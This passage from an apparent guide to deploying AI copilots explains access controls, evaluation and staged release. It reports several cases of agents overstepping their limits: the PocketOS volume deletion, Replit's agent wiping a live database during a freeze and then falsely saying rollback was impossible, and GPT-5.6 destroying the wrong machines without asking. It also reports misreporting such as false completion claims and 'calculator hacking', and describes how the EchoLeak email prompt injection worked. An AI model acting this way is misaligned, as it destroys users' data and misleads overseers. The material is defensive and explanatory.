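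The accounts also disagree about whether Railway offered limited tokens. Crane wrote that every token had unlimited power, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* partly supports both accounts. A customer can create a token in the dashboard for the whole account, one workspace, or one environment within a project. These types limit where a token works, but none is just for managing domains. PocketOS could have chosen a much narrower token, but if the domains belonged to the live service, even the narrowest type would have had to work in the live environment, where the volume was.

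Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the API can now be undone for 48 hours, the same as in the dashboard. Railway also delays deleting the backups. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose tokens, but in December the token types offered in the dashboard still differed only in where they applied.

### Which control would have been enough

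Each control below would have worked differently if it had been the only one in place at PocketOS.

| Control | Enough alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule against destructive actions | No | According to Crane, the agent already had such rules |
| A separate test environment | No | The agent was working in one, but the token also reached the live system |
| No access to files outside the task | Probably | The agent would not have found this token |
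| A token that expires after an hour | Probably | It would have been useless unless someone had just created it |
| A token for domains only | Yes | The API would have refused the deletion |
| Approval by a person | Probably | It would have worked if the API required it and the person read the request |
| Staged changes | Probably | Someone would still have had to notice the deletion among the proposed changes |
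| An undo period | Yes for the data, no for the interruption | Crane knew of the loss within ten minutes |
| A backup stored apart | Partly | PocketOS would have lost whatever it had added since the last backup |

A domain-only token would have been the most precise remedy, but someone has to foresee which permissions a task needs, and the service has to offer a token that matches. An undo period requires much less foresight and also protects against a person deleting the wrong volume, so a company that can add only one control to a destructive command should usually choose an undo period.

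Crane argues that destructive commands should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message. Typing the name would be a poor test, since an agent that can find the volume can probably find its name. A text message to a person's phone is better, provided the agent can't read the phone's messages.

Railway's dashboard already had confirmations, staged changes and an undo period for volumes, but none of these helped because the agent sent its command straight to the API. Abdelwahab now recommends that agents connect through a Railway server with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, and if it also has a command line and a powerful token on disk, it can bypass the server. Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go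 rogue" is therefore too strong.

The command line also complicates the earlier advice to list a copilot's tools and ask for the worst result of each. This advice works for a tool that only moves files to a recycle bin. A command line is a single entry on the list, but it can do anything allowed by the credentials and network connections it can reach. A coding agent that needs a command line should therefore run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that contains no live credentials and can connect only to approved addresses.

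People can't provide this protection by watching. Fadilpašić (September 2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A harness that paused after 20 deletions would have limited such a loss to 20 files. That limit wouldn't have helped PocketOS, though, because one command was enough to cause the damage.

### What an undo period misses

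An undo period helps only if someone notices the loss before it ends. A 48-hour period that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before most office workers return. The example assistant might also delete a folder that the finance department opens once a year. A longer period uses more storage and keeps data that a customer may have a legal duty to erase, but for office files 30 days is a more sensible starting point than 48 hours.

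The undo period also has to cover the way the data is lost. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help after a command inside a live database destroyed its contents. The customer had read about the PocketOS recovery and expected the same. But the volume was intact, so there was no volume deletion to reverse, and the reply was that Railway couldn't undo commands inside a database unless the customer had made backups.

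On 15 May 2026, Railway listed point-in-time recovery, a new feature that lets customers return a Postgres database to an earlier moment. Until August, customers couldn't use the dashboard to cancel the pending deletion of a storage bucket, which holds files (Railway, 2026). A team should therefore list every command that can destroy its data, including those inside the database, and practise recovering from each one.

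### The Replit freeze

A similar loss nine months earlier had a simpler cause. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service that builds and runs software from plain-language requests, when Replit's agent deleted the app's live database. Fortune reported that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

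Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters, but also explains that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent could change the database throughout. A setting that removed the agent's ability to make changes would have been more effective than the warnings.

The test and live versions of the app also shared one database, which SaaStr says it hadn't realised. Separate databases would have prevented this loss on their own, provided the agent had no credential for the live one. At PocketOS, the test environment was already separate, but the token connected it to the live system.

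After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. A company should therefore keep its own recovery instructions rather than rely on the agent that caused the loss to explain what can be recovered.

The Stack (2025) was sceptical of the story, noting that Lemkin hadn't published the exact prompts, that "production" overstated the status of a quickly built test project, and that Replit's documentation already explained rollback. These are fair reasons to doubt how much was at stake, but they don't excuse the shared database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and began separating test and live databases within days.

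Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database and reads only from a copy of it. A customer who removes a live database by mistake has seven days to ask for it back. The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it removes a column from the test database and the user then publishes the app, Replit makes the same change to the live database. Before making changes that could remove data, Replit flags them, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval. This staged process is well designed, but its last safeguard is still a person who may be tired of approving things.

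### When labels failed to keep mail out

The PocketOS agent could delete the database only because it had read a file containing a token, so restricting what a copilot can read partly restricts what it can do. It also protects information that the copilot might reveal to the wrong person.

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read too much even when it is limited to the user's own permissions. For example, a manager may have good reason to read a confidential message but not want it to appear in an AI summary. Microsoft therefore lets companies attach sensitivity labels to emails and documents and set a rule that Copilot must not process anything with a certain label. In a test described in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Copilot could report that it had found a relevant email but could not reveal its contents when the rule was working.

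In early 2026, this rule failed in two mail folders, Sent Items and Drafts, where Copilot Chat summarised messages even if they carried a confidential label. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324, attributed it to a "code issue" and corrected it centrally.

Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already allowed to see. Users had written the affected messages themselves. GMX reports that the National Health Service in England, whose support site suggested it was affected, told the BBC that the emails stayed with the people who wrote them and that the bug had not exposed patient information.

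This reply answers the most serious worry, that one employee could read another's confidential mail. But the company had set the rule to restrict Copilot itself, and the rule failed to do that. Suppose a manager has drafted a confidential message about redundancies and asks Copilot for a summary of the week to send to the team. The manager is allowed to read the draft but the team is not, and the summary could copy its contents into a new message without the label. Underhill (2026) recommends in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that companies test whether Copilot obeys their labels. They could put a harmless labelled message in every mail folder and ask Copilot about each one.

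A rule can leave gaps even when it works correctly. When Microsoft (2025) announced the block for labelled mail, it covered only messages sent on or after 1 January 2025, so the label did not protect older ones. For the most sensitive documents, Office365ITPros also recommends a separate setting that excludes entire SharePoint sites, where companies store shared files, from Copilot, so that a fault in the label check is less likely to expose them.

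### EchoLeak and the way out

CW1226324 involved no attacker, but EchoLeak showed how an outsider could exploit a copilot's reading access. EchoLeak was a flaw that let an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

The attacker only had to send the victim an email, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. When the victim later asked Copilot a related question, its search could retrieve the attacker's email along with the victim's own documents. Instructions in the email could then make Copilot put private information in its output in a form that caused the victim's software to send it to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said no customers had been affected.

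The fix dealt with this attack but not with prompt injection in general. Simon Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" when one assistant has access to private data, reads content that an outsider can write, and can send information out. An attacker can then use that content to give the assistant instructions to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft but makes the copilot less useful.

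| What the company removes | What the example assistant can no longer do | How data could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Summarise a supplier's email or look something up on the web | An employee pastes a hostile email into an internal file |
| Private data | Answer questions from the user's own mail and files, which is most of its job | Someone types a secret into the conversation |
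| Outgoing channels | Send mail outside the company or load outside images and web pages | It saves a summary in a folder that a supplier can open |

The outgoing channel is usually the capability a company assistant can most easily do without, because it can still draft an email for a person to send. But it is hard to find every channel. Besides email, web searches and calendar invitations can carry information out. So can images, because the address a program uses to request an image can contain text.

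The harness can reduce the disruption further by removing the channel only when the other two are present. Suppose that 10,000 of the example assistant's 50,000 daily requests involve outside content, 2,500 send something outside the company, and 1,000 do both. If the harness blocks outgoing messages only after the assistant has read outside content, it affects 1,000 requests a day, or one per user every five working days. Banning all outgoing messages would affect 2,500, and banning outside content would affect 10,000.

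Many of those 1,000 requests will be replies to outside mail. Exempting every reply to the original sender would be risky, because that sender may be an attacker. A safer exemption would let the assistant reply automatically if it has read only that email exchange. An attacker could then obtain little that they hadn't already seen. If the reply needs a price list or a contract, the user can choose the file and check the draft.

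The harness has to keep a record that the assistant has read outside content, even after a long conversation is summarised. It also has to mark any file the assistant copies that content into. Otherwise, instructions in the content could reappear the next day in what looks like an internal document.

Closing the outgoing channel prevents data theft, but a hostile email could still cause the example assistant to delete files, since deletion sends nothing outside. The harness should therefore also block permanent deletion once the assistant has read outside content, or at least ask the user to confirm it separately.

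### Tools and plugins from other suppliers

A company can separate these ingredients and then recombine them by installing a plugin. A translation plugin, for example, may send every document it translates to the plugin maker's server. Before approving a plugin, the company should find out who publishes it, what it can read and change, and where it sends data. It should also check the descriptions of the plugin's tools for hidden instructions, which can take effect even if the user never calls the tool.

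Reviewing a plugin once isn't enough, because an update can change what it does. A mail plugin might pass every check in March, then start sending its maker a hidden copy of each message after an update in April. The model would still call the right tool with the right recipient, and the user would approve an email that looked correct, so checks on the model's choices wouldn't reveal the fault. The company using the plugin could catch it by comparing the new version with the old one before installing it, or by allowing the plugin to connect only to the company's mail server and checking that server's outgoing mail for extra copies.

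Administrators should keep a list of permitted plugins and fix the version of each, so that updates don't install automatically. The disadvantage is that security fixes also have to wait for approval. A small team will probably manage five plugins better than fifty, and the quickest way to reduce the work is to remove those that nobody uses.

Each plugin also needs its own credential with narrow permissions, so that the company can cut off one supplier without disabling the rest. Revoking access may not end it immediately. When a user withdraws an outside app's access to Railway, the app can't obtain new tokens, but those it already holds can work for up to an hour. So if a plugin is actively stealing or deleting data, the company also has to block its network connection.

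## Testing a new version before release

Access limits reduce the harm a bad version can do, but many of the example assistant's failures, such as quoting an outdated policy, can happen without special access. To find these failures before users do, teams test each new version on stored or constructed cases, which is called *offline evaluation*. Each kind of test misses different failures, so teams combine several.

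| Test | Good at finding | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression set | The return of a known failure | Failures nobody has recorded |
| Whole tasks with side effects | Unrequested changes on the way to a correct result | Situations the test's authors didn't set up |
| Injected tool faults | Poor handling of errors and wrong data | Faults that aren't on the list |
| Adversarial testing | Weaknesses an attacker could use | How often ordinary users meet them |
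| Expert hands-on use | Faults that are hard to define in advance | Rare failures |
| Replayed conversations | Changes in how often common failures occur | Very rare failures, and some that involve tools |

### Regression sets

A *regression* is a loss of quality or safety caused by a change meant to help or to be neutral. To catch regressions, a team runs every new version on a fixed set of tasks that the copilot already handles. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. The copilot should pass nearly all of them, so that any drop in the pass rate is a warning. Tasks it still often fails belong in a separate set and can move to the regression set once it handles them reliably.

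The outdated travel policy would make a good test for the example assistant. The team could put three versions of the policy in a test folder and ask for the current one. It should also ask for the 2024 version by name, because otherwise a change that made the assistant always return the newest document would look like an improvement. Anthropic faced a similar problem with web search in Claude, and wrote tests both for questions that needed a search and for questions that didn't.

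Faulty tests can produce badly wrong scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found that some tasks were ambiguous and that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…". With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic therefore recommends tasks on which two experts would reach the same verdict, each with a worked solution that proves the task can be solved. Every run also needs a clean environment, because Claude sometimes gained an unfair advantage by reading the project history left by earlier attempts.

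The test set should grow with experience. In its training material, Anthropic asks the team responsible for an incident to write a test for it and keep that test in the set. The tests run on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's instruction files. Scheduled runs are useful for any copilot whose supplier may update the model without notice.

### Whole tasks and side effects

A copilot may report that it has sent an email when it hasn't, so a test should check whether the email arrived. It should also check what else changed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to do this without using a model as a judge. For each task, the test's author lists the changes the user has authorised. If the user asks the example assistant to send Leeds the current policy and delete the two old ones, the list contains one email and two deletions. A program then records every change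 the assistant made, checks that the goal was met, and removes the authorised changes from the record. Any remaining change is an unauthorised side effect.

Researchers ran 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Many of these changes came from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice had sent two. The right response was to ask which one, so any change counted as unauthorised, and every run automatically counted as meeting the goal. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

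That is still one in 25, and a test of task completion alone would not have detected it. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

Newer models have the same weakness. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes an employee who asked the model to delete three remote machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

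A test can check an agent's side effects without prescribing every step. Anthropic warns against requiring tool calls in a fixed order, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's author didn't expect.

### Broken tools

Tests usually run with working tools, but in use, mail servers time out and searches return stale results. *Fault injection* means causing such problems deliberately, and engineers have long used it on ordinary hardware and software. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces a later form to Netflix, *chaos engineering*, in which a company injects faults into its own live systems to see whether the service keeps working. For a copilot, the team can put a small program between the model and its tools to delay, alter or block some of the tools' replies.

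*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) compares systems by injecting seven kinds of fault, including timeouts, missing tools, incomplete replies and contradictory evidence. It uses the same random seeds for each system. A team can do the same when comparing its old and new versions, so that neither gets an easier set of faults.

Faults that produce no error message may be the most dangerous. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models. When a tool returned an explicit error, the models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. The second figure overstates how many wrong values they caught, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. None of the six was a leading model by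 October 2026, when the study appeared, so a team should measure its own copilot. The example assistant's team could do this by having the search tool return the right policy with the wrong date.

Moving to a larger model may not make a copilot better at handling tool faults. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested agents with a mix of faults based on problem reports from 1,774 public collections of tools. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger of two related models kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. Some results suggested that the harness's error handling mattered more than model size. Public reports contain too many lasting faults and too few brief ones, so the fall in scores measures behaviour under stress and doesn't predict performance in normal use.

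### Attacks and expert use

Ordinary requests rarely contain attacks, so testers have to write their own. For the example assistant, they would hide instructions in emails, shared documents and calendar invitations, then see what it does.

OpenAI tests its models on known prompt injections. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on attacks that arrive through connected services, as GPT-5.5 had. On stronger attacks through search results and function calls, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. The perfect score is weak evidence of safety, because real attackers will look for wording that isn't in the test. Testers also can't tell which model is safer from a test that every new model passes, so they have to keep inventing attacks.

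Teams should test the harness separately from the model. If the harness is supposed to block mail to outside addresses after the assistant has read outside content, a tester can bypass the model and submit the forbidden call directly. The result doesn't depend on what the model generates, so the test should pass every time. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also recommends testing the harness as ordinary software.

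Some faults are easier to recognise than to define. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users had passed its tests. People who know the work should therefore try a new version on real tasks and compare its answers with the old version's without knowing which is which. Anthropic also recommends reading full records of test runs, which can expose subtle faults and bad grading. But reviewers get tired and cover only a small sample, so their approval is poor evidence that a version is free of rare failures.

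### Removing prompt lines one at a time

System prompts tend to grow, because adding a sentence is the quickest response to a complaint. To find out what each line does, a team can use *ablation*, which means running the tests with the full prompt and then again with one line removed at a time. The removed line was probably helping if the score falls, and probably doing harm if it rises.

Testing whether each line of a 20-line prompt matters requires 21 versions: the full prompt and one version with each line removed. Running each version five times on 200 tasks makes 21,000 runs. Some of the differences between versions will be due to chance. If the team accepts a difference that chance would produce one time in 20, about one in 20 useless lines will appear to matter. The team should repeat any surprising result on fresh tasks before acting on it.

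A sensible-sounding instruction in a prompt may do nothing or have unwanted effects. Kraishan added an instruction to check each tool result and found no effect on how often two Claude models detected faults. OpenAI observed that GPT-5.6 Sol could be more likely to go beyond what users intended when the system prompt emphasised persistence.

Ablation can also make a useful line look useless. If two lines both tell the assistant to ask before deleting, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both causes failures. A line that prevents a rare failure will seem to have no effect if the tests don't include that failure. Tests can also miss a harmful line, as happened when a line in Claude Code's system prompt passed its tests but made the product worse.

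### How many trials are enough

A single run proves little because a model can respond differently to the same task. Kraishan found that two runs of the same task with no injected fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

Suppose a version completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

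(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the new version makes no wrong deletions in 1,000 test deletions, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The example assistant handles 500 deletions a day, so the new version could make up to 1.5 wrong deletions a day. The current version makes about one, so this test can't establish that the new version is better.

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 474,000 in total. The team can run fewer trials by concentrating on the risky action, in this case deletion, which is one form of what Pan and colleagues call accelerated testing. Ten thousand deletion tests contain as many deletions as a million ordinary requests, but they are useful only if they resemble the deletions that users ask for.

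The trials also have to be independent. Running 300 tasks 1,000 times each gives 300,000 results, but they can't rule out failures on kinds of task outside those 300.

Repeated runs show whether users can depend on the copilot for a task. If it succeeds 95% of the time and the runs are independent, an employee who asks for the same report every working day for two weeks has about a 40% chance of getting at least one bad report.

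A model's average success rate across many tasks doesn't show how consistently it succeeds on each one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. If it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on about 0.03% of them. It did so on 47.5%, because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

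A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 10.9%. The first figure matters if a user can try several times and pick the best draft, while the second is a better guide when the copilot sends mail or deletes files. A copilot can also reach the same result in different ways, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend measuring how much its actions and costs vary between runs.

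Comparing two versions takes more tasks than many teams expect. If the old version passes 95% of tasks and the new one 90%, the new version will fail only two or three more tasks in a set of 50 on average, a gap that chance often produces. In a set of 1,000 different tasks it would fail about 50 more, a gap that chance is very unlikely to produce. Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks suits early development, when changes tend to have large effects, but teams need a bigger set to detect a slight decline in a mature copilot.

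### Can a model grade the results?

Nobody can read 300,000 answers, so teams use *graders*, programs or models that label outputs for a defined fault. A program is better for checking facts, such as whether a file still exists. Judging honesty or tone usually takes a model, and people need to check its labels.

Kraishan compared a grader's judgements with a person's on about 100 trials. They agreed poorly when the grader had to choose between three labels for an agent's reaction, but 85.9% of the time when it only had to decide whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Simpler questions therefore help. Anthropic also suggests using a separate grader for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown".

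A grader's scores also vary from run to run. Iannillo and colleagues had their grader score each result five times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and took the median. Repeating the scoring reduces random errors but doesn't remove consistent bias.

Even an accurate grader can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose a version gives a seriously wrong answer once in 1,000 requests, and the grader catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of good answers. In 100,000 requests, it flags 90 real failures and 999 good answers, so the measured failure rate is more than ten times the true rate. If the next version halves the real failures, the number of flagged answers falls from 1,089 to about 1,045, a drop of only 4%. The team could miss a large improvement or a large decline. People should therefore check samples of both flagged and unflagged answers to estimate the grader's errors.

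### Replaying real conversations

All the methods described so far depend on someone choosing the test cases. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called *deployment simulation*, which takes test cases from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method in five steps.

1. *Sample conversations.* Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to each chosen message and discard what came after it.
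2. *Generate new replies.* Have the candidate model write the next reply in each conversation.
3. *Look for new faults.* Use an automated audit to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list.
4. *Make a forecast.* Fix the graders, then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast for the released model.
5. *Check the forecast.* After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

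The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims that work was finished. The researchers made their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the results. They tested the method on earlier models retrospectively.

The simulation was compared with OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. Those prompts cover only forbidden content. Across three releases, the rate for a given category of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because no model had produced any extremist content in that test. When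 smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

Replayed conversations also look real to a model, which matters because a model may behave better if it recognises a test. When asked to classify records of conversations and tasks, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It gave that label to at least 98.9% of records from each traditional test.

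### Where the forecasts went wrong

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better when rates changed more, and was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For example, it predicted that false statements about tools would rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 207.

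The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The previous model did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced its real rates, but the differences were large, so the test environment was the main source of error. Without that problem, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They mainly suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the live product's, and they have since corrected this.

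Tools are a harder problem because their results depend on conditions that keep changing. Suppose the example assistant's team replays last month's request to clear out old travel policies. The old files are gone, so the search finds nothing and the new version doesn't have to make the original choice. Restoring every mailbox and folder as it was may be impossible, and letting an untested version work on live files could cause the loss the team wants to prevent.

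The alternative is to have another model invent the tools' replies. If those replies are unrealistically free of errors, the test will miss any misbehaviour that follows an unexpected error. Williams and colleagues made the replies more realistic by giving the simulating model the original tool results, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of other tool replies, and read-only access to some services. To measure the effect, they had a model pick the real coding session from pairs of one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs before the improvements and 49.5% after, about the rate expected from guessing.

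Later use has given the method some support. In simulations of coding work at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts for ChatGPT, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A team that wants to learn from its forecasts has to keep the old measuring procedure until the comparison is finished. OpenAI still relies on such simulations. In September 2026, it reported that in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

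Simulating deployment cannot detect very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages and recommends continuing to run adversarial tests. For the example assistant, a failure at that rate would occur about once every four days.

### Testing without a large log

Teams without such logs can start with public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to make public. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour in the new replies were on average within a factor of about three of the rates in real use. In the related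 study by Williams and colleagues, WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing.

That is useful for ordinary chat but much less useful for a copilot that reads mail and deletes files. In the six categories most closely related to such work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

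Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare models from four companies. An OpenAI model did the grading, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. A different grader produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and could have shared the bias. Outside testers usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which made some faults harder to grade, especially concealed uncertainty.

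A company team could get more relevant cases from a small trial. If 50 volunteers use the example assistant ten times a day for 20 working days, they produce 10,000 requests. If none of them fails, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate below about 1 in 3,300. That limit is far too weak for irreversible deletions, which the team should test separately with invented files, but the trial is large enough to find many everyday faults.

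### The privacy of replayed conversations

OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations only from users who allowed it to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Before replaying the rest, it automatically removed account details and identifying information, and it published only totals.

A company copilot poses a harder problem, because its users' mail contains messages from customers and suppliers who never agreed to a test. Removing names may not be enough, since colleagues could tell who a redundancy letter is about from the job title and date. The company should keep test copies of the mail within systems already allowed to hold it, restrict who can read them, and delete them after the test. If the new version uses a different provider's model, the company also has to check that it is allowed to send old messages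 to that provider.

Privacy filters can distort the forecast. If people with sensitive questions opt out more often, the replay will contain too few of those questions. OpenAI's exclusions removed much of the use most like that of a workplace copilot. A team should therefore state which users and kinds of request its results don't cover, and test those cases with invented data.

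## Releasing a new version in stages

A version that has passed its tests can still fail for users and requests that the tests left out. A team can limit the damage by releasing it in stages. The team's own staff use it first. Then it runs on live requests without users seeing its output. Volunteers try it next, followed by a small random share of users, and the team increases that share until everyone has it. If the version does badly at any stage, the team stops the release and returns users to the previous version (a *rollback*). A rollback can't restore a deleted file or recall an email, so the limits on what a copilot can do have to stay in place at every stage.

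### Staff use and the shadow run

In the example company, about 50 people who build and support the assistant could use the new version for their own work, making 2,500 requests in a working week. They know how the old version behaved, so they can notice changes that no test measures. But they also tend to avoid the assistant's known weak points, and few of them do finance or personnel work. The testers and the people whose mail and files they handle bear most of the risk. Before the trial starts, the team should agree how long it will last, which faults would end it, how testers can report a doubt they can't prove, and who must answer that doubt before the release goes further.

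In a *shadow run*, the harness sends a copy of each live request to the new version while the old version keeps answering the user. The user doesn't see the new version's answers, and the harness blocks any action that would change something. Unlike deployment simulation, which replays old conversations, a shadow run uses requests as they arrive, so the user's files are still available. The team can compare errors, delays, costs and the tools each version tries to use. If the old version proposes 500 deletions a day and the new one proposes 900, the team can find out why before the new version can delete any files.

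A shadow run becomes less realistic once the new version does something different from the old one. For example, if the new version asks which of three policies the user wants, it gets no reply. The run also can't show whether users would notice a mistake. It poses little risk to users beyond having a second model read their mail.

The team should decide beforehand which tools are safe to run twice, since even opening a message may mark it as read. It should also decide how long the run will last and which differences people will examine. If the two versions propose different actions in 2% of requests, that makes 1,000 cases a day. Reviewers could read all the cases that involve permanent deletion or outside mail, and a sample of the rest. An engineer should be able to end the run at once if an action gets past the block.

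### Volunteers

An *opt-in preview* gives the new version to people who ask for it. The team can learn whether they find it useful and what unexpected things they do with it. The volunteers have accepted the risk, but the people they write to haven't.

Volunteers are seldom typical users. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered Dots, its always-on personal agents, to subscribers on its more expensive Pro plans, whom it described as "really eager early adopters". Such people may forgive faults that would annoy others, or be skilled at avoiding them. If 250 enthusiasts at the example company try the new assistant but hardly ever delete files, a good result is little evidence of how well it handles deletions.

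The team should therefore compare the volunteers' requests with other users' before relying on the failure rate among volunteers. It should also decide beforehand how volunteers can switch back, which faults will end the preview, and who can end it. Two weeks is a reasonable minimum for the preview, because people use a new feature differently once the novelty has worn off.

### Canary releases and A/B tests

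In a *canary release*, a team gives the new version to a small share of users and increases that share only if agreed measures stay at acceptable levels. In an *A/B test*, the team gives two versions to randomly chosen groups over the same period and compares the results. The team can use the same groups to limit harm and to measure the difference between versions.

Assigning versions at random makes the groups similar apart from chance differences, and running the versions over the same period avoids comparing a quiet week with the end of the financial year. The harness should assign versions by user, because if it assigned them by request, one person could get both in a morning and wouldn't know what to expect.

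When 1% of 5,000 users get the new version, 50 people who didn't volunteer face its risks before the other 4,950. Their ordinary work can reveal serious faults, but a slight rise in failures will probably go unnoticed until more people have the new version. After full release, everyone faces the risks and the team has no comparison group, so it may not know whether a rise in failures comes from the new version or from a change in people's work. The team can keep a comparison group by leaving a few users on the old version for another month.

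### How long a comparison takes

Suppose the old version fails on 1 request in 1,000 and the team wants to know whether the new one fails on 2. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of requests needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% *power*. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, each group needs about 23,500 requests.

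| Share of users | Requests a day | Days to reach 23,500 | Chance that a 1-in-100,000 failure appears on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 47 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 5 | 5% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 1 | 22% |

If the team compares the 1% with everyone still on the old version, rather than with a group of equal size, it needs about 31 days instead of 47, which is still a long time for a copilot that changes every week.

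Staying at 1% also doesn't reduce the number of extra failures that occur before the team can detect a doubled rate. Doubling adds one failure per 1,000 requests, so the new version will have caused about 23 extra failures by the time it has handled the required 23,500 requests, whether that takes 47 days at 1% or five at 10%. The small share is useful against large faults, which take fewer requests to detect. If the rate rose tenfold, to 10 failures per 1,000 requests, the team would need only about 1,060 requests per group, or just over two days at 1%. The example assistant could therefore spend three days at 1% and then move to 10% for the longer comparison needed to detect a doubling.

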